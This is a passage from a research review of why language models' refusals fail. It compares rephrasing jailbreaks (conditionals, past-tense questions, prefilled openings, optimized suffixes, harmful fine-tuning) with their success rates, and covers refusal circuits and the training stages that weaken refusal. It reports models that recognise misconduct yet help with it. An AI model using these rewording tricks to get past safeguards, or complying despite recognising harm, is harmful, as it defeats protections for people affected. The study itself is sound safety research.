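Models also differ in how often they refuse after recognising harm. Wu and colleagues steered three models towards harmful readings of 100 ambiguous prompts. When Qwen and Mistral gave a harmful reading, they refused more than 93% of the time. Llama refused only 9.5% of the time, and usually wrote something dark with a warning attached. Some of the prompts were story openings, and a grim continuation of a story does not clearly call for refusal, so Llama's low refusal rate may reflect the prompts as much as the model.

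Even a well-measured pattern may be specific to one trained network. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found that the jailbreaks that work on a small model can change from one pretraining run to another, even when the data stay the same. Researchers have mostly measured harmfulness and refusal directions in one released version of each model. If the model were pretrained again, the same attack might act on different features.

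## Whether commands get more harmful help than questions

Researchers have reported opposite effects from changing a question into a command, the simplest way to recast a request. In some experiments, models gave more harmful help when told to do something than when asked about it. In others, they refused commands most reliably and complied more often with questions and hypotheticals. These results can all be right, because a question and a command may differ in grammar, in what the user would receive, and in how closely they resemble the requests in the model's safety training data.

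### Where commands got more help

Bianchi and colleagues tested whether refusals learned from questions carry over to commands. They drew 2,000 questions at random from a collection that hired workers had written to provoke an Anthropic model. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe replies, most of them refusals, and reword each question as an instruction, which they paired with the same reply. They then trained LLaMA 7B on general examples plus safety data containing the questions, the instructions, or an equal mix of both.

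Training on questions made the model safer, but it still obeyed malicious instructions more often than a model trained on instructions or on a mix of both. The gap is hard to compare with other studies because it is a difference in average scores on an automatic harm scale, not a count of harmful replies.

The rewriting often changed the kind of text requested as well as the grammar, so a model trained only on the questions may have failed to refuse requests for lists, guides and poems because it had never learned to. The general examples may have added to the problem. If most were commands with helpful replies, the model could have learned to refuse only questions.

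Bianchi and colleagues also gave the same models 218 commands on hate speech and controversial topics, along with the matching "Do you think that" questions. Every model gave safer replies to the questions, including the one trained without safety data. A model would argue for a prejudiced claim when told to, even though it rejected the same claim when asked whether it agreed.

### Where models refused commands most

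Klerings and colleagues found the reverse in 16 open models, two from each of eight families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared eight phrasings, and conditionals, which put the request as a hypothetical, worked best against every model. Over ten tries, the success rate of conditionals exceeded that of plain commands by between 15 percentage points (Tulu 3 70B) and 71 points (Apertus 8B). Larger models were not reliably better, and in three families this gap grew with size.

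The table breaks down the results by form for the smaller Gemma 2 2B, which was studied in more detail. It shows how many of 100 harmful requests the model answered and how many of 100 similar-looking harmless requests it refused, with the randomness in its replies turned off. The stop-sign versions only illustrate the forms.

| Form | Illustration | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
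|---|---|---|---|
| Command | List the tools for cutting down a stop sign. | 0 | 25 |
| Statement | I want to know which tools cut down a stop sign. | 2 | 30 |
| Passive question | How is a stop sign cut down? | 10 | 8 |
| Present question | How do people cut down a stop sign? | 11 | 16 |
| Future question | How will people cut down stop signs? | 12 | 16 |
| Past question | How did people cut down stop signs? | 17 | 17 |
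| Noun phrase | Tools for the removal of a stop sign | 21 | 13 |
| Conditional | If someone wanted to cut down a stop sign, what would they need? | 24 | 8 |

Moving from commands to conditionals reduced refusals of harmful requests by 24 and refusals of harmless ones by 17. So the conditional form made the model less likely to refuse borderline requests in general, rather than simply hiding the harm in some of them, and some of the lost refusals had been mistakes. The model also refused almost all the harmful requests phrased as statements, even though statements are not commands. Klerings and colleagues suggest that commands and statements both make the user's harmful intent more explicit. If they are right, explicitness could explain part of the apparent effect of the imperative.

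An earlier attack had used one of these forms. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, 20 times each. GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests, 57% on the first rewording, and 88% on at least one of the 20. With 20 rewordings, the attack also succeeded on 53% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27% to Llama 3 8B. Questions about the future worked less well, reaching 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude. These rates depend on which model judges the responses. The figures above use GPT-4 as the judge, while Llama 3 70B put the past-tense rate at 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude.

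The past-tense attack also turns commands into questions. In Gemma 2 2B, rephrasing commands as present-tense questions raised the number of harmful requests answered from 0 to 11, and putting the questions in the past tense raised it to 17. About two-thirds of the increase therefore came from the question form.

A user who rewords a command as a past-tense question can also end up requesting less. In one example, a command to write a social media post encouraging a dangerous habit became a question about how people had encouraged it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the attack less effective on very specific requests, such as a poem glorifying a particular event. With OpenAI's o1 reasoning models, the judges counted many replies as successes even though they were less useful than a direct answer, such as general advice on writing an article instead of the article itself.

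In other tests, phrasing a request as a question made little difference. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of 440 unsafe instructions, also rephrases each one as a question. Six of eight models fulfilled 1 to 13 percentage points fewer of the questions than of the original instructions, and the other two fulfilled 2 points more. The largest drops were in Mistral 7B and OpenChat 3.5, which already fulfilled about two-thirds of the original instructions.

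Newer commercial models also seem fairly stable when phrasing changes. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports tests of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 in which the benchmark's six writing styles, including questions, slang and misspellings, raised the average share of requests fulfilled by only about 0 to 2 percentage points. That average could hide a larger effect of questions, since slang alone raised GPT-5.5's rate by 9 points. Persuasive arguments affected the Claude models far more, raising Sonnet's rate from 18% to 45% and Opus's from 23% to 48%.

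Some of the disagreement with Klerings and colleagues comes from their counting method. In Gemma 2 2B, the gap between commands and conditionals was 24 points with one reply per request and 60 points with ten tries. *SORRY-Bench* uses one reply per request and has no conditional form. This doesn't explain the 11-point rise for ordinary questions in Gemma 2 2B, which might come from differences in the requests, the rewording or the judge.

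### An internal signal for commands

To find out why form matters, Klerings and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of separate features, only a few of which are active on any given text. They looked for features in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B that could raise the refusal signal further on. If *R* is the strength of activity along the refusal direction at layer 15, and *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, then

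$$RG_i=d_i\cdot\nabla_x R$$

estimates how much *R* would rise if the feature became slightly more active on prompt *x*. They averaged this over harmful conditionals that the model had answered, since those lay close to the point where it would start refusing. They kept features that were more active on commands than on conditionals in separate collections of ordinary sentences, and picked the most promising by reading automatically written descriptions.

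The strongest candidate was a feature described as "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands". Amplifying it made the model refuse every harmful question, statement, noun phrase and conditional that it had previously answered. Amplifying random features to the same strength led to refusal in 18% of cases. Turning the feature down on harmful commands was much less effective, ending the refusal 23% of the time but producing a harmful answer only 8% of the time. In Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, amplifying similar features restored refusal in 97% and 98% of cases.

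Phrasing a request as a command is not enough alone to trigger refusal. Three of the models refused at most 1% of 60 everyday requests phrased as commands. But amplifying the feature in Gemma 2 2B also made the model refuse 49% to 66% of the harmless borderline-set requests it had previously answered, depending on their form. Klerings and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on harm and command form together. In the hypothetical formula from the previous section, command form would be one of the familiar cues in *S* and would add to the refusal signal from the harm itself.

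The random features are a weak comparison, however. The researchers chose the command feature partly because it raised the refusal signal, and used the strength that raised it most, but they didn't select the random features for their effect on that signal. A fairer control would have been a feature that affected refusal just as strongly but had no connection to grammar. The experiment shows that a feature associated with commands can cause refusal. It is less certain how much the feature contributes in normal use, since suppressing it rarely led to harmful help.

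The same researchers used probes to check whether the models could still detect harm in the less familiar forms. They trained each probe only on commands, then tested it on new requests in all eight forms. Accuracy was about 70% on every form, while attack success varied widely, as we would expect if models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. But guessing would give 50%, and 70% is too low to show that a model recognised the harm in the particular requests it answered. The low accuracy may partly reflect a hard test, since the harmless requests were on similar topics to the harmful ones.

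### Changing the safety data

Most of the post-training prompts that Klerings and colleagues examined were commands, and 96% to 97% were in the active voice. The prompts people write themselves seem more varied. In *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026), imperatives fell from 34.1% of prompts in 2023 to 28.0% in 2025, while questions seeking information stayed at about a third.

A shortage of questions in the safety data does not easily explain the weakness. The safety portions of the Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 collections are more balanced between commands and questions than the rest of the data, yet both model families were still vulnerable. Klerings and colleagues argue that the imbalance in the remaining data outweighs the better balance in the safety data.

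They tested the role of safety data by training three versions of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on a tenth of the Tulu 3 SFT collection. One had no safety examples, one had safety examples phrased as commands, and one had them in a mixture of forms. In the last two, safety examples were 1% of the training data. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded within ten tries.

| Form of the test request | No safety data | Safety data as commands | Safety data in mixed forms |
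|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Statement | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Conditional | 90 | 85 | 8 |
| Noun phrase | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Present question | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Past question | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Future question | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Passive question | 76 | 49 | 13 |

Training on safety data phrased as commands cut the success rate of harmful commands to zero and that of the four kinds of question by 27 to 36 points, but barely affected conditionals. The mixed data cut the conditional rate from 85% to 8%, and the average over all eight forms from 41% to about 12%. Scores on general tests, including one for instruction-following, hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the forms covered by safety data affect which requests a model refuses, and a simple case of mismatched generalization.

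In the model without safety data, commands already succeeded less often than conditionals, 38% of the time against 90%. Safety training on commands widened this gap from 52 points to 85. The initial gap may exist because the base model learned from web text that refusals often follow commands, or because the other forms asked for information that was easier to supply. The experiment does not distinguish these possibilities.

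Harmful commands also succeeded more often after training on the mixed data (23%) than after training on the command-only data (0%). Klerings and colleagues suggest this happened because the mixture contained fewer safety examples phrased as commands, and because most of the general training data still rewarded the model for obeying commands. The override view predicts this second kind of conflict, but both factors changed together, so the 23% does not measure the effect of that conflict alone.

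The results in Bianchi and colleagues look less contradictory in this light. Their model was weak against commands after training on safety questions, much as this one was weak against conditionals after training on safety commands. In both cases, refusal carried over only partly to forms that were not in the safety data. Mixed data helped in both experiments, although Bianchi and colleagues did not see a comparable loss of safety on commands.

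Fine-tuning on targeted data also worked against harmful requests phrased in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary conversations plus 394 past-tense requests paired with refusals. These came from 50 of their 100 original requests, and they tested the model on the other 50. When refusals made up 2% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%. At 5% it fell to zero, which shows that the model had learned to refuse past-tense questions on new subjects. But the share of harmless requests it refused also rose, from 3% to 22%.

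### When the question asks for something else

The largest recent effect in favour of questions comes from requests for help with scientific misconduct, such as inventing data or hiding a flaw in a method. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do About It?* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its benchmark has 270 research scenarios, each with one legitimate request and four improper ones that range from blatant to well disguised.

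Each model judged whether fulfilling a request would be misconduct, and separately received the request to carry out. The models identified 92% of the improper requests but refused only 58%. They identified 91% of the best-disguised requests and refused about a third. Of all the improper requests each had identified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 5.9% and GPT-4o with 72.5%.

The 92% overstates how well the models can tell good requests from bad ones, because they also labelled about a quarter of the legitimate requests as misconduct. When asked to carry out the legitimate requests, they refused only 2%. The models apparently need less evidence to call something misconduct than to refuse it, which explains part of the gap between how often they recognise misconduct and how often they refuse it. The models also judged the requests in a separate conversation, and they may not make the same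 judgement while carrying out a task.

To test what affects refusal, Meguimtsop and Acuna had a language model rewrite requests one feature at a time and kept the rewrites that passed a check. Of these, 32 turned an instruction to do something into a question about whether doing it was acceptable. With this change, refusals across the eight models rose from 52% to 88%, a gain of 36 points (95% confidence interval 29.7 to 42.2). Other changes had smaller effects. Stating the facts the user wanted to conceal raised refusals by 16 points, and stating the user's personal motive raised them by 8.

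The 36-point difference arises partly because the question and the instruction ask for different things. If a researcher tells a model to write a methods section that leaves out the use of synthetic images, the model can comply only by producing misleading text. If the researcher asks whether leaving this out is acceptable, the model can say no, which answers the question fully and gives no improper help. Only the instruction forces the model to choose between obedience and safety. Comparing the question with a command to state whether the omission is acceptable would have isolated the effect of phrasing, since both ask for the same answer.

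In the same study, Meguimtsop and Acuna left the user's instruction unchanged but added a system prompt telling the model to state, before responding, whether fulfilling the request would facilitate misconduct. Refusals of improper requests rose from 58% to 87%, while refusals of legitimate ones rose from 2% to 6%. So models can refuse commands nearly as often as they reject the same conduct in a question if they assess the request first. This supports the view that models often recognize misconduct but don't use that recognition when deciding whether to refuse. The effect on the best-disguised requests varied by model, with refusals rising from 8.5% to 86% in DeepSeek V3.2 but only from 5.6% to 31.1% in Llama 4 Maverick.

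How often models recognize a harm but help anyway also varies with the subject. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), open models correctly identified the harm and still gave guidance in 4% of trafficking cases and 79% of surveillance cases. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) uses the term "judgment-action gap" for a similar mismatch, in which a model calls an action wrong as an observer but takes it when placed in the situation.

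Changing what a request asks for can remove refusals as well as increase them. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took 265 requests that a model had refused on some tries and answered on others. The requests asked for usable content, such as instructions, code or text to send, and Jordan rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. After the rewrite, 263 of the 265 were answered on all four tries. If the rewriting had made no difference, about 29 would have been answered on all four by chance.

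These 263 cases can't be counted as successful jailbreaks, because the original requests came from benign and controversial collections, not the clearly harmful one, and an explanation may be safe to give. Jordan also had no control that reworded a request while still asking for usable content, so the new wording could explain some of the effect. Still, the result was nearly complete, so what a request asks the model to produce probably matters a great deal.

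The main experiment in Jordan shows that asking for an opinion does not guarantee an answer. Its 60 test questions asked which organisation of a given type was, for example, least honest or least competent. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when asked directly, but 65.8% of the time when it had just refused a more extreme version of the question. The same sequence lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 24.7% to 1.7%. The final question was word for word the same with and without the earlier one, so neither its grammar nor what it asked the model to produce could have caused these changes.

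### Grammar, product and safety data

The studies compared here changed different things when they moved between questions and commands.

| Comparison | What else changed | Which got more help |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you think" questions and commands (Bianchi and colleagues) | An opinion became an argument for the claim | Commands |
| Eight forms of a request (Klerings and colleagues) | Little by design, though some forms may ask for less specific content | Questions and conditionals |
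| Direct requests and past-tense questions (Andriushchenko and Flammarion) | Tense, and often how specific the answer had to be | Past-tense questions |
| Instructions and questions about permissibility (Meguimtsop and Acuna) | An act became a judgement about the act | Instructions |
| Usable content and explanations (Jordan) | Possibly the wording and grammar | Explanations |

Open models tended to give less harmful help in response to commands than to questions when both asked for roughly the same content. They had learned to refuse the instruction-like form best. Commands got more harmful help than questions that a model could safely answer with "no". Both patterns can occur in one model. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model gives harmful help on 20% of commands, 30% of questions asking for the same content, and 5% of questions asking whether the act is acceptable. Someone who compared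 only the commands with the acceptability questions would find questions safer by 15 percentage points, even though phrasing the same request as a question made the model less safe.

Even the eight-form comparison does not completely isolate the effect of grammar. Klerings and colleagues told the rewriting model to preserve the meaning of each request, but a question about the past cannot ask for a new blog post in quite the way a command does. The judge then assessed whether the reply was harmful, not whether it contained exactly what the original command requested. Some of the apparent advantage of questions may therefore come from answers that are harmful but less useful.

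These results count against the simplest version of the override view, which holds that requests get past refusal because they look like instructions. If that were true, the plainest commands should have succeeded most often, but they were among the least successful forms in the eight-form tests. A narrower version could still be right, in which models comply because of the particular product the user wants or because of added rules about how to reply. The results for permissibility questions are consistent with this version because such questions remove the conflict, but they are equally consistent with models recognising harm and failing to act on it.

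The evidence for cue-matching is stronger, because changing only the forms of the safety examples changed which harmful requests got through. This evidence comes mainly from open models with up to 70 billion parameters and from 100 English requests. Writing style had a small average effect in GPT-5.5 and the newer Claude models, so the problem may be less severe in current commercial systems. However, those tests left out the conditional form that worked best elsewhere.

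## Which stage of training creates the weakness

Klerings and colleagues produced the weakness without any RLHF. One of their versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which had only supervised fine-tuning, learned to refuse harmful commands but still answered 85% of harmful conditionals within ten tries. RLHF is therefore not necessary to cause the weakness, though it could still make it better or worse. Developers of open models often release a checkpoint from each stage of training, so researchers can test them all on the same harmful requests to see at which stages refusal appears and fades.

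### Refusal in base models

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests from the BeaverTails collection to three models they describe as only pretrained. Llama 3 8B explicitly refused 48% of the requests, Qwen 2.5 7B 35% and Mistral 7B 16%. On HarmBench, another set of requests, the models refused 55%, 61% and 36%, respectively. The Mistral model seems not to be a base model, however, because the paper's appendix identifies it as the Instruct version.

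These rates seem to contradict *How I Aligned Your Model*, which reports near-zero refusal in base checkpoints and reliable refusal after instruction tuning. Some of the difference probably comes from the choice of models and prompts, since that study used multilingual attacks and openings that invite toxic text. The method of counting refusals also matters, and Yu and colleagues counted any direct statement declining the request, as well as stock phrases. Base models also often give no usable reply. In a separate study of four base models, human raters found only 1% to 6% of replies to ordinary instructions acceptable. A rambling continuation of a harmful request is neither a refusal nor an answer, so a low rate of harmful answers does not imply a high rate of refusals. Some recent base models refuse fairly often, but none of these results shows one refusing dependably.

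Pretrained models may have learned to refuse from the web, which by 2024 contained many chatbot refusals. Whatever the source, the output-layer experiment by Chen and colleagues implies that, even before safety training, Llama 2 had a direction that can drive refusal.

### Refusal circuits

Yu and colleagues went further and looked for a refusal circuit, a small set of neurons that can produce refusals without the rest. They left the weights alone and searched for a mask *m*, a list of ones and zeros that keeps or removes each neuron in the model's feed-forward layers. In simplified form, the search minimized

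$$L_{\text{refuse}}(m)+L_{\text{comply}}(1-m)+\lambda\,\overline{m}$$

The first term is small when the kept neurons alone make refusals likely, and the second is small when the remaining neurons make harmful answers likely. The last term penalizes the average share of neurons kept. The search found a circuit with under 1% of the neurons in each model. The circuit alone refused every BeaverTails request, while the rest of the network refused none.

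The 100% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search used only harmful prompts and could have chosen a circuit that refuses everything. Choosing which neurons to keep is also a kind of training, so it may create a behaviour that the intact model lacked. Removing the circuit is a better test because it shows what the base model loses. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench, in percent.

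| Model | Intact | Circuit removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 48.4 | 91.2 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.7 | 88.7 | 64.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 42.1 | 88.1 | 35.2 |

In Llama, removing the same number of random neurons did almost nothing, so the effect is specific to the circuit. In Qwen, removing random neurons produced more than half of the rise. Even in Llama, the comparison is biased toward finding an effect specific to the circuit, because the search explicitly optimized the remaining neurons for compliance.

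To see how alignment changes refusal circuits, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on refusals and repeated the search at successive checkpoints, starting each time from the previous circuit. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either. Overlap between neighbouring circuits fell from 98% to 78%, and overlap with the original circuit fell to about 60%. Circuits from independent searches at a single checkpoint overlapped by only 26%, so a model contains many possible refusal circuits, and neighbouring circuits look similar partly because each search started from the previous one. The results are consistent with fine-tuning gradually changing existing circuits, but they don't rule out that it also builds new ones.

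Fine-tuning only the neurons in this circuit, which the base model already had, gives further evidence that they matter. It cut the success rate of HarmBench attacks on Llama from 50.3% to 5.7%, while ordinary LoRA training cut it to 17.0% and training the same number of random neurons cut it to 18.9%. But it did little against harmful requests worded to resemble harmless ones, lowering the rate only from 64.5% to 62.0%, while LoRA lowered it to 50.5%.

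### What supervised fine-tuning adds

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested how well a base model can already follow instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes −log π(*y*|*x*), which teaches the model to give reply *y* to instruction *x*. Their method, response tuning, removes every instruction and minimizes −log π(*y*), so the model is trained only on what an assistant's replies look like.

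Llama 3.1 8B, trained on only the replies in the Alpaca dataset, gave acceptable answers to 97% of 805 test instructions, compared with 99% for a model trained on instructions with their replies and 5% for the base model. On a test that splits prompts into separate requirements, the model trained on replies met 69% of the requirements, and the one trained with instructions included met 77%. So this base model could already work out what a user wants. Training on the pairs mainly taught it to attend to details such as format, and form instructions exploit that attention.

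An and colleagues then added refusals to 1,000 ordinary replies, again without the requests that prompted them. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused, averaged across four benchmarks, when the ordinary data came from Alpaca.

| Model | Replies only, no refusals | Replies only, 500 refusals | Pairs, no refusals | Pairs, 500 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 21 | 45 | 19 | 90 |
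| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 88 | 32 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 62 | 38 | 91 |
| Mistral 7B | 21 | 49 | 20 | 89 |

Gemma 2 9B learned to refuse the right requests almost as well from refusals alone as from requests paired with refusals. It had never seen a harmful request next to a refusal, so it must have matched the two using what it learned in pretraining. The refusals helped because they included a description of what was being declined, such as instructions for committing a crime. In the other three models, pairs worked much better, so supervised fine-tuning also teaches a link between requests and refusals, in addition to drawing out an existing one. Safety data that cover only some wordings of requests can leave that link incomplete.

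Across all four models and three datasets, models trained on instruction pairs with no added safety examples refused 13% to 41% of harmful requests. An and colleagues did not run the untrained base models on these benchmarks, so we can't tell whether the instruction data raised or lowered refusal. The source of the replies seems to matter. Llama 3.1 8B refused 65% of the harmful questions in XSTest after training on Alpaca, whose replies GPT-4 wrote, and 35% after training on Dolly, whose replies people wrote. Llama may have picked up some of GPT-4's caution from its replies.

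Compliance was higher in other experiments, such as one by Bianchi and colleagues in which a LLaMA 7B model trained without safety data gave 44 unsafe replies out of 50. Together, these results suggest that training on instruction data turns a model that often fails to answer into one that answers most requests, including harmful ones it was never trained to refuse.

### From fine-tuning to the finished model

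*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* has the most complete comparison of training stages. It tested twelve versions of Olmo 3 7B on two sets of harmful prompts. Ai2 built two assistants from the same base model. Instruct answers directly, and Think writes out its reasoning first. The table shows the percentage of final answers that a Claude model judged unsafe.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
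|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced nearly all of the improvement. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both assistants. On SORRY-Bench, reinforcement learning lowered the rate again, but only Think ended below its level after SFT. The final Instruct model's rise on SORRY-Bench is about 4 of 440 prompts and could easily be chance. On AILuminate, unsafe answers rose from about 58 to about 118 of 1,200, which is too large a rise to dismiss as chance.

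Think was less safe than Instruct at both stages, but the two were trained on different data. Writing out the reasoning may also make answers less safe. The same study turned thinking mode on and off in four Qwen3 models without changing their weights. With thinking on, unsafe answers rose by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, though the smallest rise, in the 8B model, could be due to chance.

*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) found a different result for preference training in the larger Olmo 3.1 32B. The prompts contained examples of an assistant complying with harmless requests, followed by a harmful request. After supervised fine-tuning, more of these examples made the model more likely to comply with the harmful request. After DPO the effect was no longer detectable, and reinforcement learning lowered compliance further. In this model, preference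 training seems to have weakened the link between general cooperativeness and harmful help, which causes jailbreaks according to the override view.

The two results don't directly conflict, because the 7B comparison counted unsafe answers to plain requests, while the 32B study measured how far harmless examples could shift the model. A model can get worse on one measure and better on the other. How a model answers plain requests is also a poor guide to how it answers recast ones. In the same audit as the Olmo comparison, Qwen 2.5 1.5B fulfilled 13.1% of harmful requests in their original wording and 91.5% when they were recast in the most effective of 20 styles.

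### The algorithm and its data

The released checkpoints differ in both training method and training data, so a rise in unsafe answers after DPO could come from either. Ai2 also released versions of Olmo 3 7B trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, each on a different kind of task, and these come closer to separating the two. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench were 10.3% after training on instruction-following, 25.7% on code, 35.1% on mathematics and 55.7% on general tasks, compared with 39.0% for the base model. Reinforcement learning could make the model much safer or much less safe, depending on what it rewarded.

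The instruction-following result fits poorly with the override view, which would predict more harmful compliance from a model trained specifically to obey. The mismatch would be smaller if that model followed the form of a harmful request without supplying much content, and the unsafe rate alone can't rule this out.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* applied different updates, all unrelated to safety, to the same starting model, a version of OLMo 2 1B that had learned to refuse in supervised fine-tuning. DPO on 60,000 pairs chosen for general helpfulness cut the model's refusal rate on harmful requests by an average of 32.2 percentage points across three benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on a single arithmetic task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, cut it by 16.9 points. Neither update rewarded harmful answers. DPO reduced refusal less at a lower learning rate, so how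 much training changes the model matters as well as what it trains on.

Refusal may be unusually fragile in models this small. Cao and colleagues found that brief fine-tuning on mathematics mostly left refusal intact in models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Even when a small model stops refusing, it may not give a harmful answer, because it may fail to give a useful one.

DPO has the opposite effect when the training data is about safety. Yu and colleagues applied it to pairs of safe and harmful replies, using ordinary LoRA training, and attack success on HarmBench fell from 50.3% to 17.0% in Llama 3 8B and from 34.0% to zero in Qwen 2.5 7B. Supervised fine-tuning on refusals gave almost the same results, 17.0% and 0.6%. In Mistral 7B Instruct, attack success was 0.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 16.4% after DPO, but the two methods used different datasets, so the difference can't be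 attributed to the algorithms alone.

Training on safety pairs does not always work, however. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, training accuracy was nearly perfect and the reward margin reached 1.0, yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. With β at 0.1, that margin means training had multiplied the odds of a refusal over the paired harmful answer by exp(10), or about 22,000. DPO compares only the two replies in each pair, so these odds can rise this much while other harmful answers remain likely.

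The examples used in a training stage can also matter, even when the method stays the same. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) filtered post-training data from the Tulu collection and found that training on the filtered data lowered attack success in four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, while scores on capability tests stayed similar. Removing examples at random did not reliably help. In Qwen 3 1.7B, the success rate of optimized suffixes rose from 47.7% with the full data to 52.0% after random removal. Some ordinary-looking training examples therefore seem to weaken refusal more than others.

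### Safety material in pretraining

Pretraining affects which jailbreaks work best, even when developers add nothing about safety. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found that the most effective jailbreak on a small model can change from one pretraining run to the next. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to use this stage to make models safer. They scored web text for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite risky passages with context and warnings. They turned the worst passages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses, and then into short moral lessons. They also inserted a special tag into unsafe text so that a decoding method called SafeBeam could avoid continuations likely to produce the tag.

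They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured attack success at three points, in percent:

| Point in training | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44 | 11 |
| After safety fine-tuning | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics problems | 38.8 | 8.4 |

After safety fine-tuning, the two models were indistinguishable on standard tests. Further training on harmless school mathematics then removed most of the ordinary model's protection but little of the other's. So two models can refuse equally well at first but differ greatly in how much of that behavior survives further training, and the difference can come from pretraining.

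When Maini and colleagues kept only the safest web text, attack success, measured after the same mathematics training, rose from 38.8% to 43.8%. They suggest that a model trained without text about harm does not learn how to respond to it. Adding the rewritten passages lowered the rate to 33.6%, then refusals lowered it to 25.1% and moral lessons to 20.0%. The tags account for the remaining drop to about 8%. Introducing the tags only during instruction tuning left the rate near 30%.

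In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) later attacked the released version of this safety-pretrained model. It refused nearly all direct requests, but prefilled openings and optimized suffixes often succeeded. Fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the attack success rate above 75%, and it stayed above 60% even with SafeBeam.

A small synthetic experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that removing harmful text from the training data isn't enough, partly because models can work out harmful answers from harmless text. They trained models on invented facts about drugs and their effects, where the only harmful question was which drug would cause a given injury. After they removed every statement that answered this question, prefilling attacks still succeeded 30.6% of the time, because the model could work backwards from harmless warnings about side effects. When they removed the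 warnings too, attacks almost always failed, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

Their alternative is to train the model to label text as safe or unsafe as it goes. They inserted a short label after roughly every 100 words of pretraining text and used the same format in supervised fine-tuning. The resulting 1.7-billion-parameter model had an attack success rate of zero after further training on mathematics and 7% after training on harmful examples. When the labels were only in the fine-tuning data, the model flagged 80% of unsafe replies instead of 91%, and it stopped labeling sooner when trained on harmful examples.

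These low rates depended on the provider mixing a few of the model's original fine-tuning examples into the new training data and beginning each reply with the token that starts a verdict. Without these two safeguards, attack success rose to 20.8% after training on mathematics and 79.5% after training on harmful examples. Anyone who downloads an open model can omit both. Verdicts in pretraining therefore made the habit easier to preserve, but not permanent.

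The timing of safety text also matters. *Similar Models Learn Differently* changed only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, about 1% of the total at that point. One model was trained on ordinary web text and the other on harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe replies. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the second model refused no more than the first. But its refusal then fell by 24.0 points under the same DPO, compared with 32.2 for the first model, and by 6.1 points under the arithmetic training, compared with 16.9.

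The researchers trained two models on the same safety text and the same web text, but in opposite orders. The model trained on the safety text last lost about 21 points on average, while the other lost about 36. The benefit shrank as pretraining grew longer, from 9.1 points when the window followed 49 billion tokens to 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion, so a window of this size would probably do little for a modern commercial model. The protected model also refused more harmless requests, which suggests that it kept more of a general tendency to refuse than a better judgement of harm.

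### Does RLHF instil the weakness or reduce it?

Most of the recent evidence concerns training methods other than the original form of RLHF. Olmo 3 uses DPO in its preference stage, and its reinforcement learning relies heavily on rewards that a program can check. InstructGPT did use RLHF, but with preferences that put helpfulness first, so its greater toxicity on request doesn't show what RLHF would do with other preferences. Rewarding refusals could have had the opposite effect.

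We could say that RLHF creates the weakness only if recast requests succeeded more often after RLHF than before it, in a comparison that ruled out the new training data as the cause. The available stage comparisons mostly use plain requests and change the data at every stage. The claim that RLHF improves safety has a similar problem. Finished assistants are far safer than base models on plain requests, but in Olmo 3 7B, supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of that improvement before preference training began.

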